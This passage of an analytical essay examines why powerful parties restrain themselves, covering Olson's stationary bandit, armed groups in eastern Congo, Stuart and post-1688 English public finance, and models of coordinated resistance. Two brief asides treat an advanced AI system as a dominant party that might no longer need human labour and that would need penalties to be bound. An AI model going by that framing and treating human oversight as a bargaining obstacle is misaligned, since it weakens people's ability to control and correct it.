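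Whether Gauthier's conclusion holds depends on how likely coercion is to return. Under the 75 and 25 deal above, the weaker person gets 25. Breaking it would bring 10 if the stronger person went back to coercion, but 35 if they could not. If q is the chance that coercion returns, breaking the deal is worth 35 − 25q on average, so the weaker person will keep it only if q is more than 0.4. Gauthier's conclusion therefore holds for a master who has really disarmed, but not for one who can quickly rehire the guards. Buchanan's contract relies on that possible return to anarchy. Keeping the guards on call costs money, however, and if it costs more than 15, the stronger person would do better to go on coercing and keep the 60.

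Gauthier thinks that rational people should adopt the disposition that serves them best overall, rather than choose the act that benefits them most at every moment. He recommends a disposition he calls constrained maximization, a readiness to cooperate with others who are disposed to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit them more. He adds that people should cooperate only on terms that are roughly fair, because anyone known to accept unfair terms will be offered nothing better.

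Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected in 1987 that a person who refuses every unfair agreement also gives up those that would leave them better off. In the example, someone who turns down 25 may be left with 10. Refusal works only if it brings a better offer, and here it wouldn't, because the stronger person would rather keep the 60 from coercion than accept a fair 50. Others must also be able to tell that a person is disposed to refuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt whether people can do this reliably.

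Gauthier concedes that where people are unequal, one party may do best by coercing the other, and his theory gives that party no reason to stop. His argument explains why a strong party would offer fairer terms if coercion used up a lot of its resources or would be hard to resume once stopped. It doesn't apply to the humans in Hume's example, who can take what they like from the weaker creatures without losing anything.

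### Why accept one rule for everyone

Even a party that could demand privileges may prefer one rule for everyone. Such a rule can still leave shares unequal, since a law that protects everyone's property also protects large estates. The stronger side's choice depends on how much less it would get under the rule than with privileges, and on what it would save by giving them up.

An equal split may be easier to agree on than terms that reflect strength. Those terms require the parties to agree on how strong they are, and each has a reason to exaggerate. In the first example, the stronger side would get 80 instead of 75 if it could convince the other that its disagreement payoff was 70 rather than 60. Even honest parties might choose different formulas, as the musicians' case shows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no single solution is clearly best. If Luke and Matthew alternate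 evenings, they don't have to measure anything, and either can tell when the other breaks the rule. The economist Thomas Schelling called outcomes that stand out in this way focal points, and thought them especially useful when there are many possible agreements.

The claim that hidden information obstructs agreements has good theoretical support, but the claim that strong parties solve this problem by accepting equal rules has less. The best-known model of how equal division spreads comes from Skyrms. Pairs of players each claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Successful claims become more common over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, 62 per cent of 10,000 runs from random starting points ended with everyone claiming half. The other main outcome was a mixture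 of players who claimed a third and players who claimed two thirds. But all the players in this model are equally strong, so it helps explain why equals split a good evenly, not why a stronger party would accept an even split. A rule such as "the king decides" can also be simple without being impartial.

The stronger side may also expect others to challenge its privileges. Suppose privileges bring it 75 in a year when nobody contests them. When the weaker side does contest them, cooperation stops and the stronger side gets only its disagreement payoff of 60. If this happens in a fraction c of years, privileges are worth 75 − 15c a year on average. An uncontested uniform rule that gives the stronger side 70 a year is better for it if c is more than one third. Buchanan expected people to press for new terms when they thought renegotiation would bring them much more than the existing terms,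 so privileges are most vulnerable when the balance of power shifts.

This reason is sound, but its strength depends on how often challenges occur and whether the uniform rule would prevent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia only conjectures that some bargaining solutions would produce contracts better able to survive new members or new technology. A stronger side that expects no serious challenge has little reason to give up its 75, and if a uniform rule gave it less than 60, the stronger side would challenge the rule.

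## A lasting stake in what weaker parties produce

A stronger side that nobody can challenge may still take less than it could if it has a stake in what the weaker side produces. For example, if humans ate corn that Hume's powerless creatures grew, taking the whole crop would leave the creatures no reason to plant another. How much the stronger side takes depends on how large its stake is and how long it expects to keep that stake.

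### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of the bandit leader White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits soon moved on and Feng kept collecting taxes. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) built a theory of government on this preference.

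Roving bandits have little reason to leave anything behind, because the next band will take it. Suppose ten bands raid the same village and each is equally likely to arrive next year. A band can eat the seed corn now, which is worth 20, or leave it to produce a crop of 50. It has only one chance in ten of taking that crop, so sparing the seed is worth 5 to it. A bandit who drives out the other bands and takes half of every crop gets 25 by sparing the seed. This "stationary bandit" also has a reason to stop other people from robbing or killing the farmers, because his income depends on what they produce. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

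Olson thought governments of large populations normally began this way and never by agreement. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, found evidence against this in ancient southern Iraq. When a river shifted away from farmland, the land became useless without canals, so bandits had less to take and people had more need to coordinate. States formed there, and people built canals and paid tribute. But even if the first governments began in cooperation, Olson may still be right about how a ruler who already has power will use it.

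### How much a ruler takes

High taxes discourage work, so beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money. Suppose that a population would produce 100 without taxes and 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t. A ruler who lives on taxes alone receives

100 × t(1 − t).

A small increase in the rate t changes the ruler's revenue in proportion to 1 − 2t, which is positive when t is below one half and negative when it is above. The ruler therefore takes half of output. At that rate output is 50 and the ruler gets 25, whereas a rate of 90 per cent would bring in only 9.

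McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, extended the argument to a ruling group that also earns income in the market. When taxes reduce output, the group loses some of its own earnings. If it earns a quarter of all market income, it receives the taxes plus a quarter of what is left after tax:

100 × [t(1 − t) + ¼(1 − t)²] = 25 × (1 + 2t − 3t²).

This is largest when 2 − 6t = 0, so the group sets a rate of one third. If it earns half of all market income, it receives

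100 × [t(1 − t) + ½(1 − t)²] = 50 × (1 − t²),

which is largest when t is zero.

| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate | Output | Rulers get | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

McGuire and Olson call a group with a large enough share a "super-encompassing" interest, which taxes only to pay for things that benefit the whole economy. Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, add that such a group treats powerless outsiders as well as it treats itself. By contrast, Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has a reason to keep seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains.

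These results assume that the rulers pay the same tax rate as everyone else. If the group that earns half of market income could tax only outsiders, without affecting its own output, it would take half of what they produced and get 62.5 instead of 50. The model does not explain why a strong group would accept a uniform tax.

### Why the ruler pays for roads

A ruler who takes half of all output also gets half of any increase in it. Suppose a road costs 10 and would raise what the population could produce without taxes from 100 to 150. If the tax halves production, actual output would rise from 50 to 75 and the ruler's revenue from 25 to 37.5. The ruler gains 12.5, which is more than the road costs. The same applies to courts, flood defences and anything else that makes the whole territory more productive. Olson's general rule is that a ruler stops spending when the last unit spent raises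 output by one divided by the ruler's share. For example, a ruler who gets a third of any increase stops when one more unit of spending would add less than three units of output.

The ruler will therefore refuse some projects that would benefit the population. If the road raised potential output only to 136, revenue would rise by 9, less than the road costs. The ruling group that earns a quarter of market income would gain 12 from the same road, and the group that earns half would gain 18, so both would build it.

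People can't easily make up the difference themselves. Azfar and McGuire show that a democratic local government that could add its own taxes to an autocrat's would choose not to tax. In the example, even with the road built, a local tax on top of the autocrat's 50 per cent could raise at most 8.5, which is less than the road costs.

However, selfish rulers do not always spend less on public goods. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found that heavy taxation can deplete the tax base so badly that the ruler invests more to offset some of the loss. He notes that his model leaves out how far ahead the ruler looks and the costs of collecting taxes and staying in power.

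### Short reigns and other incomes

The ruler in these examples expects to collect taxes indefinitely. If he expects to lose power soon, he may do better by seizing property outright. Suppose that a herd of cattle would bring him 60 if he seized and sold it, or 10 a year in taxes, starting now. With a discount factor of δ, the taxes are worth 10/(1 − δ) today, so he leaves the herd alone only if δ is at least 5/6. If he values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, δ is 0.95 times his chance of keeping power, and the figures are:

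| Chance of keeping power each year | Value of taxing the herd | Value of seizing it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 103 | 60 |
| 90% | 69 | 60 |
| 80% | 42 | 60 |
| 50% | 19 | 60 |

The ruler seizes the herd if his chance of lasting another year is below about 88 per cent. By the same reasoning, Olson argues, a ruler with little time left gains by repudiating his debts and debasing the currency. A ruler with no interest in future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish a king a long life. He thinks they often accepted hereditary succession, even though the king's son was almost never the best person for the job, because a king who cares about his heirs looks further ahead.

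Another source of income can also weaken the ruler's stake, but only if it competes with taxation. A ruler who receives a fixed 20 a year from abroad still does best by taxing at one half, because that 20 doesn't depend on the tax rate. But if a mine under the farmland would bring him 40 a year and taxing the farmers brings him 25, he gains by driving them off. He would also lose his stake if he could produce the same goods without the farmers, just as an advanced AI system might be able to produce goods without human labour.

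### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Researchers have few records of how bandits become rulers, because statistics usually come from governments that already exist. Sánchez de la Sierra's *On the Origins of the State* (2020) studies this process in eastern Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and people still remembered it happening. His team reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. In each village, surveyors spent a week interviewing households privately and training local history specialists, then compared the households' and specialists' accounts at a day-long meeting.

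The study uses two price shocks that began far from Congo. In 2000, after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, the price of coltan, a mineral used in the console, jumped from $90 to $590 per kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset, and by 2012 it was up to six times its earlier level. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which an armed group can easily see and tax at a roadblock, while a gold miner produces a few grams, which are easy to hide. If armed groups settle where they can collect taxes, the two shocks should have different effects.

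Sánchez de la Sierra found that when the coltan price rose, armed groups took control of coltan mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. When the gold price rose, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, and charged miners for work permits. He reports that doubling the coltan price raised the chance that an armed group controlled a coltan mine by about 7 percentage points. Doubling the gold price raised the chance that a group controlled a gold-mining village by about 12 points and provided security there by 15. The coltan effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could ship the heavy ore.

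These effects are moderate, and the coltan boom also brought a lot of fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold areas. When a resource is valuable, rival groups have a reason to fight over its producers, though the group that wins control may then have a reason to protect them.

The study also supports the point about competing incomes. Higher gold prices led groups to set up tax offices and courts in the villages, but higher coltan prices had the opposite effect. When the same groups were compared over time, their chance of running a tax office in a coltan village fell by about 8 percentage points, as did their chance of running a court there. Groups could tax the ore on the road, which was simpler than governing the people who lived nearby.

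Whether villagers benefited depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Rule by a local or regional militia raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and rule by units of the Congolese army, which ran their own protection rackets, raised it by 0.32. Groups from outside the area also taxed villagers and offered protection, but their rule brought no clear gain. He suggests that militias and soldiers cared more about the population, in which case the benefits did not come from self-interest alone. But regional militias account for most of the militia effect, and only 20 per cent of households that had lived under them considered them legitimate, so goodwill is probably not the whole explanation.

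### When a group can no longer tax

A military campaign later provided a more direct test of the time horizon. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) studied the FDLR, a notoriously brutal armed group founded by former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. By 2008, it controlled 18 of the villages in the sample, nearly all of them in one chiefdom. It collected about $500 a year in poll tax from each village, ran courts in almost all of them and rarely pillaged them. In 2009, 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest but did not destroy it, and they guarded the villages too poorly to stop night raids.

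The FDLR then began to plunder the villages it had taxed. It taxed all of them in 2008 but 10 per cent in 2011, while the share it pillaged rose from about 5 to 34 per cent. Pillaging did not increase in other villages. One fighter told Henn and colleagues that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." They also found no significant rise in attacks meant to punish villagers or conquer territory, so revenge and war are unlikely to explain the change.

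This is good evidence that the prospect of future taxes had protected the villagers. It doesn't show how a group would behave if it could still tax for one more year, because the campaign ended both its current taxing and its future income. In the 2025 version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn and colleagues add that the government's negotiating with rebels instead of attacking them avoided this plunder but encouraged new rebel groups to form.

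### Settled rule that keeps people poor

Even a ruler who expects to stay may have reasons to hold back the economy. After 1996, the United States deported many members of the gangs MS-13 and 18th Street to El Salvador, where they took over parts of the capital. In *Gangs, labor mobility, and development*, Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi (2025) compared people inside gang territory with people living 50 metres outside it. Households inside had $350 less income a month, in a sample averaging $625. The 1992 census, taken before the gangs arrived, shows no such gap.

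Residents of gang territory earned less mainly because the gangs restricted movement across their borders to keep out police and rivals, so residents couldn't reach the larger firms that paid better. Melnikov and colleagues found that extortion was equally common on both sides of the border, so it does not explain the gap. They point out that, under Olson's theory, gangs should raise residents' incomes in order to extort more from them.

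The calculation used for the herd also shows why a gang might keep its borders closed even if opening them would raise its income. Suppose the gang collects 10 a year with closed borders and has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year. Opening the borders would raise its income to 15 a year but lower its chance of survival to 85 per cent. If the gang values future income as much as present income, its expected total income is 10/0.05 = 200 with closed borders and 15/0.15 = 100 with open ones. A long horizon makes a ruler care about future output, but it also makes him care about staying in power, and he may keep people poor to do so.

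In Medellín, Colombia, by contrast, gangs closer to the state governed more over time, mainly where the potential drug income was greatest. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues found this by using a 1987 change in the city's internal borders that placed some blocks closer to state security forces than others. Gang leaders said they governed neighbourhoods to protect their drug income from the police. Income from another source, such as drugs, can therefore give a gang a reason to provide order, if orderly and loyal residents help it avoid arrests.

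### Restraint without a right

In all these cases, the stronger party decides how much restraint is worthwhile. Villagers had paid the FDLR for years, but they could not hold it to the arrangement once it stopped profiting from their taxes. Olson thinks a ruler has good reason to promise never to confiscate property, since people invest more when they feel secure. But an autocrat can by definition overrule every judge, so nobody can enforce the promise. Olson could find no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. A ruler might therefore gain by accepting limits he could not later remove.

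Even while it lasts, this kind of protection covers people only to the extent that the ruler profits from them. Low taxes are not a right if the ruler can raise them whenever his share of market income falls. Someone too old or ill to work may add nothing to the ruler's revenue, and then his stake in the economy gives him no reason to protect them.

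## Accepting limits in order to be trusted

Nobody can hold Olson's autocrat to his promise to respect property, and he has the same difficulty when he wants to borrow. The lender hands over money now and has to trust the ruler to repay it later. *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* cites the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who reported in 1625 that almost all jurists thought human law could not enforce a king's contracts with his subjects. A ruler who can refuse to repay therefore loses loans he would like to have.

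### What a ruler's word is worth

Suppose that a ruler owes 10. If he refuses to pay, he keeps the 10 but nobody lends to him again. If he pays, he can go on borrowing, which is worth 2 a year to him from next year on. With a discount factor of δ, that future credit is worth

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ)

today. He repays if this is at least 10, which requires a δ of at least 10/12, or about 0.83.

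In a war, a ruler may lose his throne before he can borrow again, so he gives the future less weight. If that weight, δ, falls to 0.7, future credit is worth only 4.67 to him and he gains 5.33 by defaulting. He would still repay if others could impose a loss of 5.4 on him for defaulting.

| Discount factor | Value of future credit | Gain from default now | Penalty needed for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
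| 0.9 | 18 | 10 | None |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.67 | 10 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The penalty can benefit the ruler. Without it, lenders who expect a war can work out that he will default, so they don't lend. If he can be punished, they lend, and he never suffers the penalty because he prefers to repay. A selfish ruler should therefore want others to be able to punish him, as long as he values the loans more than the freedom he gives up.

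Lenders can't always offset the risk of default by charging more interest. If they thought the ruler had a one in five chance of defaulting, they would need to charge about 31 per cent to earn as much on average as from a safe loan at 5 per cent. But the extra interest increases the debt, which gives the ruler more to gain by defaulting, so they may prefer to lend very little.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, identify war as an important reason why a ruler's concern for his reputation often fails to protect lenders. Wars in early modern Europe were frequent and increasingly expensive, and many rulers defaulted during them. A new source of money could have the same effect. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale and could lend to him instead. In the model, even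 a patient ruler with a δ of 0.9 defaults if another lender reduces the value of his old credit from 2 a year to 1, because that credit is then worth only 9 in total.

### Forced loans under the Stuarts

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were short of money from the start. Their subjects expected them to pay for ordinary government out of their own income, about half of which came from Crown lands. They sold the lands to cover yearly expenses, so their income shrank further. Parliament could vote them taxes but wanted limits on royal power in return, which they refused. They turned instead to loans that people made under threat. North and Weingast list four:

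| Year | Amount | Interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–5 | £111,891 | 10% | £20,362 still unpaid in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 still unpaid in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, later 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

The 1617 loan was supposed to last one year. James I paid the interest for that year, then kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and later cut the rate without asking the lenders. When it demanded another loan in 1626, it imprisoned leading figures who refused or pressed them into service abroad. By the 1630s it could not borrow from London or foreign lenders.

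The Stuarts treated other promises in much the same way. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt. The courts offered little protection, because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. James and Charles each dismissed a chief justice who had ruled against the Crown.

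Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649. Lenders became more willing to deal with the Crown after the monarchy returned in 1660, and Charles II owed them over a million pounds when he suspended payments in 1672.

### Borrowing after 1688

When William and Mary replaced James II, Parliament took much more control over government finances. According to North and Weingast, the Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans. Parliament could also audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament began to reserve particular taxes for the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to one large loan to form the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government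 stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop payments too, and the government would have trouble using the money it had just borrowed.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million |
| 1695 | £6.2 million | £8.4 million |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million |
| 1700 | £3.2 million | £14.2 million |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million |

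Government debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years, from 2 or 3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent interest on a long-term loan in 1693, 6.3 per cent in 1697, 8 per cent in 1698 and 3 per cent by 1731.

England was fighting France for most of those nine years. In the repayment model, a ruler's unsupported promise is least believable during war, yet lenders provided far more than they had ever lent the Stuarts in peacetime. This is good evidence that they were relying on more than William's concern for his reputation.

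North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to the arrangement. Parliament had already removed two kings and could remove another. It also voted him enough tax to govern and to fight France, so he had less reason to seize property.

### What interest rates can show

The falling interest rates are weaker evidence than the growth in debt. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Their working paper *Constitutions and Commitment*, which shares its main title with North and Weingast's article, reports that the extra interest lenders charged Britain for the risk of not being repaid even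 rose in the decades after 1688.

Rates in London had also been falling long before the Revolution. *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century* (Sussman, 2022) uses the account books of the Corporation of London, the City's government, to measure the interest rates it paid. Its rate fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century and briefly reached 4 per cent in 1680, about the same as in Amsterdam. The two cities' rates moved apart after 1688 and did not converge again until the 1730s. The Corporation could borrow at lower rates than the king because lenders trusted it more, but it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683.

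Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that lenders deal with an untrustworthy ruler mainly by limiting how much they lend and for how long. Nobody had voluntarily given the Crown a long-term loan before the Revolution, so there is no earlier long-term rate to compare with later ones. England's long-term debt was zero until 1693, then £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that the amount of lending matters more than interest rates, which they call a "red herring".

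This reply successfully defends the claim that the government gained access to credit, but it doesn't show that lenders felt safe, since they charged 13.5 per cent on long-term debt in 1694. By 1699 the rate had fallen to 8.5 per cent, which suggests that lenders grew more confident as they watched the new system work.

### Who wanted the lenders repaid

A parliament that can punish a default may not want to. After 1688, most members of both houses were landowners, who paid heavy taxes to service the debt and could have lowered those taxes by defaulting. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that lenders were safe only when the Whig party had enough power to protect them. City of London financiers held perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the seats in the Commons. They supported Whig landowners on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession, and in return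 those landowners voted to repay the debt. Between 1694 and 1715, thirty directors of the Bank of England were Whigs and only three were Tories.

The Tories, who were hostile to the Bank and the land tax, took over the ministry in 1710 and won a landslide in the Commons that October. The Bank's share price fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it made holders of short-term navy debt accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead of payment. Interest rates dropped sharply after the Whigs returned to power in 1715. Peace had also come by then, but England had been at war since 1702, so war alone doesn't explain the 1710 rise. Using the few long-term loans made between 1690 and 1730, Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, estimates that rates were about two percentage points lower under full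 Whig control of Parliament than under full Tory control. He dates the consolidation of the financial revolution to 1715, almost three decades after the change of monarch.

Stasavage finds an even clearer case in France, where the Crown was deep in debt when Louis XIV died. Several ministers wanted the Regent, who governed for the child Louis XV, to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, expected the assembly to help the Crown by defaulting on its debt. Its members would come mostly from the provinces, while the Crown's creditors were mostly in Paris, so they would prefer bankruptcy to new taxes. An assembly could have limited the Regent's power and still left the lenders worse off.

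The Regent defaulted without the assembly, then approved a national bank in 1716. He could close the bank whenever he liked, so its founder, John Law, had to keep him happy. The bank issued far too many notes, prices in Paris rose by 70 per cent in about a year, and the inflation wiped out much of the Crown's debt. A ruler gains little trust by setting up an institution that he can control or abolish.

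### Control of the money

Pincus and Robinson point out that many of the rules North and Weingast credit to the Revolution were older. Parliament had abolished the royal courts that bypassed the common law in 1641, for example, and had set up committees to examine royal spending decades before 1688. In their view, Parliament had the power after the Revolution to enforce laws that kings had evaded. It met every year from 1689, and its average session between then and 1714 passed more than twice as many statutes as before.

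Cox finds an important new limit in the length of Parliament's tax grants. He measures how much of the king's income it could cut off. If T is yearly revenue that will end in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is permanent revenue and r is the interest rate used for discounting, the measure is

T/(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T).

William and Mary had an income of about £2.9 million a year. Even if £0.69 million of that was permanent, Parliament could end the other £2.2 million within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that potential loss was worth £2.0 million, or 69 per cent of their annual income. For James II, who had received most of his revenue for life, the equivalent share was about 7 per cent.

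Parliament was more willing to vote taxes once it could withdraw them. Receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, but had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. The king therefore had far more money under the tighter limits.

Parliament also gained control over new borrowing. North and Weingast think that requiring Parliament's consent protected lenders because Parliament could veto a default, but Cox objects that no such veto is possible when the taxes reserved for a loan fall short. Either the king or Parliament can then cause a partial default by refusing to agree to a new tax. Parliament could, however, stop the king from taking on debts that Parliament didn't intend to repay.

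Cox also doubts that the threat to depose the king did much to restrain him, because carrying it out would be so dangerous. In the repayment model, a ruler who sees a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 100 expects to lose only 5 on average, so he still defaults. A certain penalty of 5.4 is enough to make him repay. Cutting off the king's money in the middle of a war was risky too. Parliament found a less drastic punishment by threatening to withhold money until the king dismissed ministers it blamed for bad policy. The king would lose a minister rather than a war or his throne, so he had more reason to expect Parliament to act on the threat.

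### Whether the Crown chose its limits

The creation of limited monarchy in England is poor evidence that strong rulers bind themselves to gain trust. For decades, Parliament offered the Stuarts money if they would accept limits on their power, and they refused. Cox thinks they did so because they wanted absolute power. North and Weingast write that the new institutions were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown" and that the Crown nearly won. They think it probably would have won if it had controlled a standing army.

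William's later concessions fit the mechanism better. He wanted the customs revenue for life, as James had received it, but Parliament granted it for six months, then another six, then a year, then four years. He also refused to share control over borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and his customs revenue was about to expire. He was bargaining with people who had helped to make him king and could refuse him money, but in Cox's account the Crown did get its money in return for giving up power.

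Whether a ruler accepts limits depends partly on how much he values the power he would lose. Suppose that accepting limits brings him loans worth 2 a year in peacetime but takes away control he values at 3 a year. He refuses, but would accept if a war raised the value of the loans to 6, especially since nobody will lend on his word alone. When peace returns he would like his old powers back, so lenders will trust the limits only if he can't easily undo them. Parliament made them harder to undo by granting taxes only for short periods and by forbidding a peacetime army without its consent.

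A strong party that needs credit may accept limits from a body that can already hurt it, but the need for credit doesn't create that body. In England, Parliament had gained the ability to hurt the king through a century of conflict, during which its members also learned that they had to act together against him. Anyone hoping to bind an advanced AI system by contract would likewise need a way to penalize it for a breach.

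Protecting lenders from the king did not require rules that treated everyone alike. Cox concludes that the Revolution did little to change the enforcement of ordinary property rights. Parliament mainly represented the wealthy, and it reserved customs, excise and coal duties to pay the government's creditors.

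## Who can punish the strongest party

Lenders who distrusted the Stuart kings could refuse to lend, but most subjects could not stop dealing with the kings. Leeson and Suarez (2016) point out in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* that the threat to end a relationship, which enforces many private contracts, does little against a ruler because few citizens can afford to emigrate.

An outside enforcer can't solve the problem of restraining the strongest party, because anyone able to do so would be stronger still and would need restraining too. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, note that Jean Bodin and John Austin shared Hobbes's view that law can't bind the government that makes it. But several weaker parties may together be stronger than the ruler, even though none of them could rule the others. They have to act together, and each needs a reason to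 join in.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler faces two groups that can stop him only if both resist. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) adapts this model for the laboratory. When the ruler robs one group, that group loses 6 but he gains only 3, because the seizure destroys half of what he takes. He can also give 1 of the 3 to the other group.

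Suppose that the ruler starts with 6 and each group with 8, that resisting costs a group 1, and that a ruler whom both groups resist ends up with nothing:

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler robs nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler robs both, neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Ruler robs one or both, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

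If the ruler robs both groups, the groups are in a stag hunt. Each gets 7 if both resist, but a group that resists alone gets only 1, so each may prefer to put up with the robbery and keep 2.

The ruler is safer if he robs only A. B gets 9 by standing aside and at most 8 by resisting, so a selfish B never resists, and A has no reason to resist alone. The ruler ends up with 8, but the total for all three falls from 22 to 19.

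B may decide differently if it expects to be robbed later. Suppose the ruler will leave both groups alone for good if B helps A now, but will otherwise rob one group every year and pay the other. Helping costs B 2 this year. In each later year B would get 8 if it had helped, and an average of 9 − 7v if it had not, where v is the fraction of years in which B is the victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, B gains by helping if v is more than about 17 per cent. If B is certain to remain the ruler's favourite, it never gains by helping.

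The ruler can also use repetition to deter resistance, by punishing any favoured group that resists. In Cason and Mui's experiments, leaders targeted people who had resisted the exploitation of someone else despite benefiting from it. Leaders divided the other players less often in repeated games than in a single round, but still did so at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before.

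Communication worked better than repetition alone. The two responders could privately signal whether they intended to resist, and this substantially reduced exploitation even though the signals weren't binding. Cason and Mui later ran the game with a group making each decision and found the same rates of resistance and exploitation.

This only partly supports an account based on self-interest. In a single round, a selfish beneficiary gains nothing by resisting, so talk should make no difference, but in earlier experiments it did. Cason and Mui explain this by supposing that some people dislike exploitation enough to oppose it even when doing so leaves them worse off.

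### A line that everyone can see

The more harshly failed rebels are punished, the more confident a group must be that the other will join it before it resists. Suppose the ruler in the example robs both groups, and a group that resists alone loses 1. Each group should then resist if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will. If a group that resists alone loses 10, that chance must be at least two in three. Groups will seldom be that confident if they disagree about what the ruler is allowed to do.

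A written pact has no force of its own, but it can make a threat of joint resistance believable by listing the acts that count as a breach. Each group then knows that the other has seen the same breach, and that the other knows this too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, describe Weingast's constitutional standards as red lines that coordinate opposition. Weingast applied the idea to England after 1688, among other cases.

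*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) extends this reasoning to legal order in general. Its model has no police, and ordinary people impose every penalty, for example by refusing to deal with someone who has broken a rule. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains that people need both a reason to join in punishment and a shared standard for what deserves it. An institution that announces the standard can change behaviour without having any force of its own.

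Hadfield and Weingast's model predicts that people will join in punishing wrongdoers only if the institution that coordinates them is, among other things, stable, open, clear and universal. A strong party may therefore have a reason to accept impartial rules, because if it needs many people to help punish those who wrong it, it may have to offer them rules that protect them too. The argument is weaker for a party whose own guards can do the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they can't yet say how to create such an order where none exists.

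### Supporters who can bring a ruler down

A ruler's own supporters are often better placed to punish him than the general population. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler benefits from giving his supporters the means to punish him. In his model, a leader needs captains to win power and defeat later challengers, and promises to pay them after victory. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

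Suppose that ruling brings in 100 a year, that a challenger appears once every five years on average, and that the ruler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The ruler and each challenger have 75 captains, who will fight for 0.5 a year each. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the captains, the ruler's position is worth

yearly income after wages ÷ (0.05 + 0.2 × chance of losing a battle).

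| What the ruler does | Keeps each year | Chance of beating a challenger | Value of his position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays all 75 captains | 62.5 | 50% | 417 |
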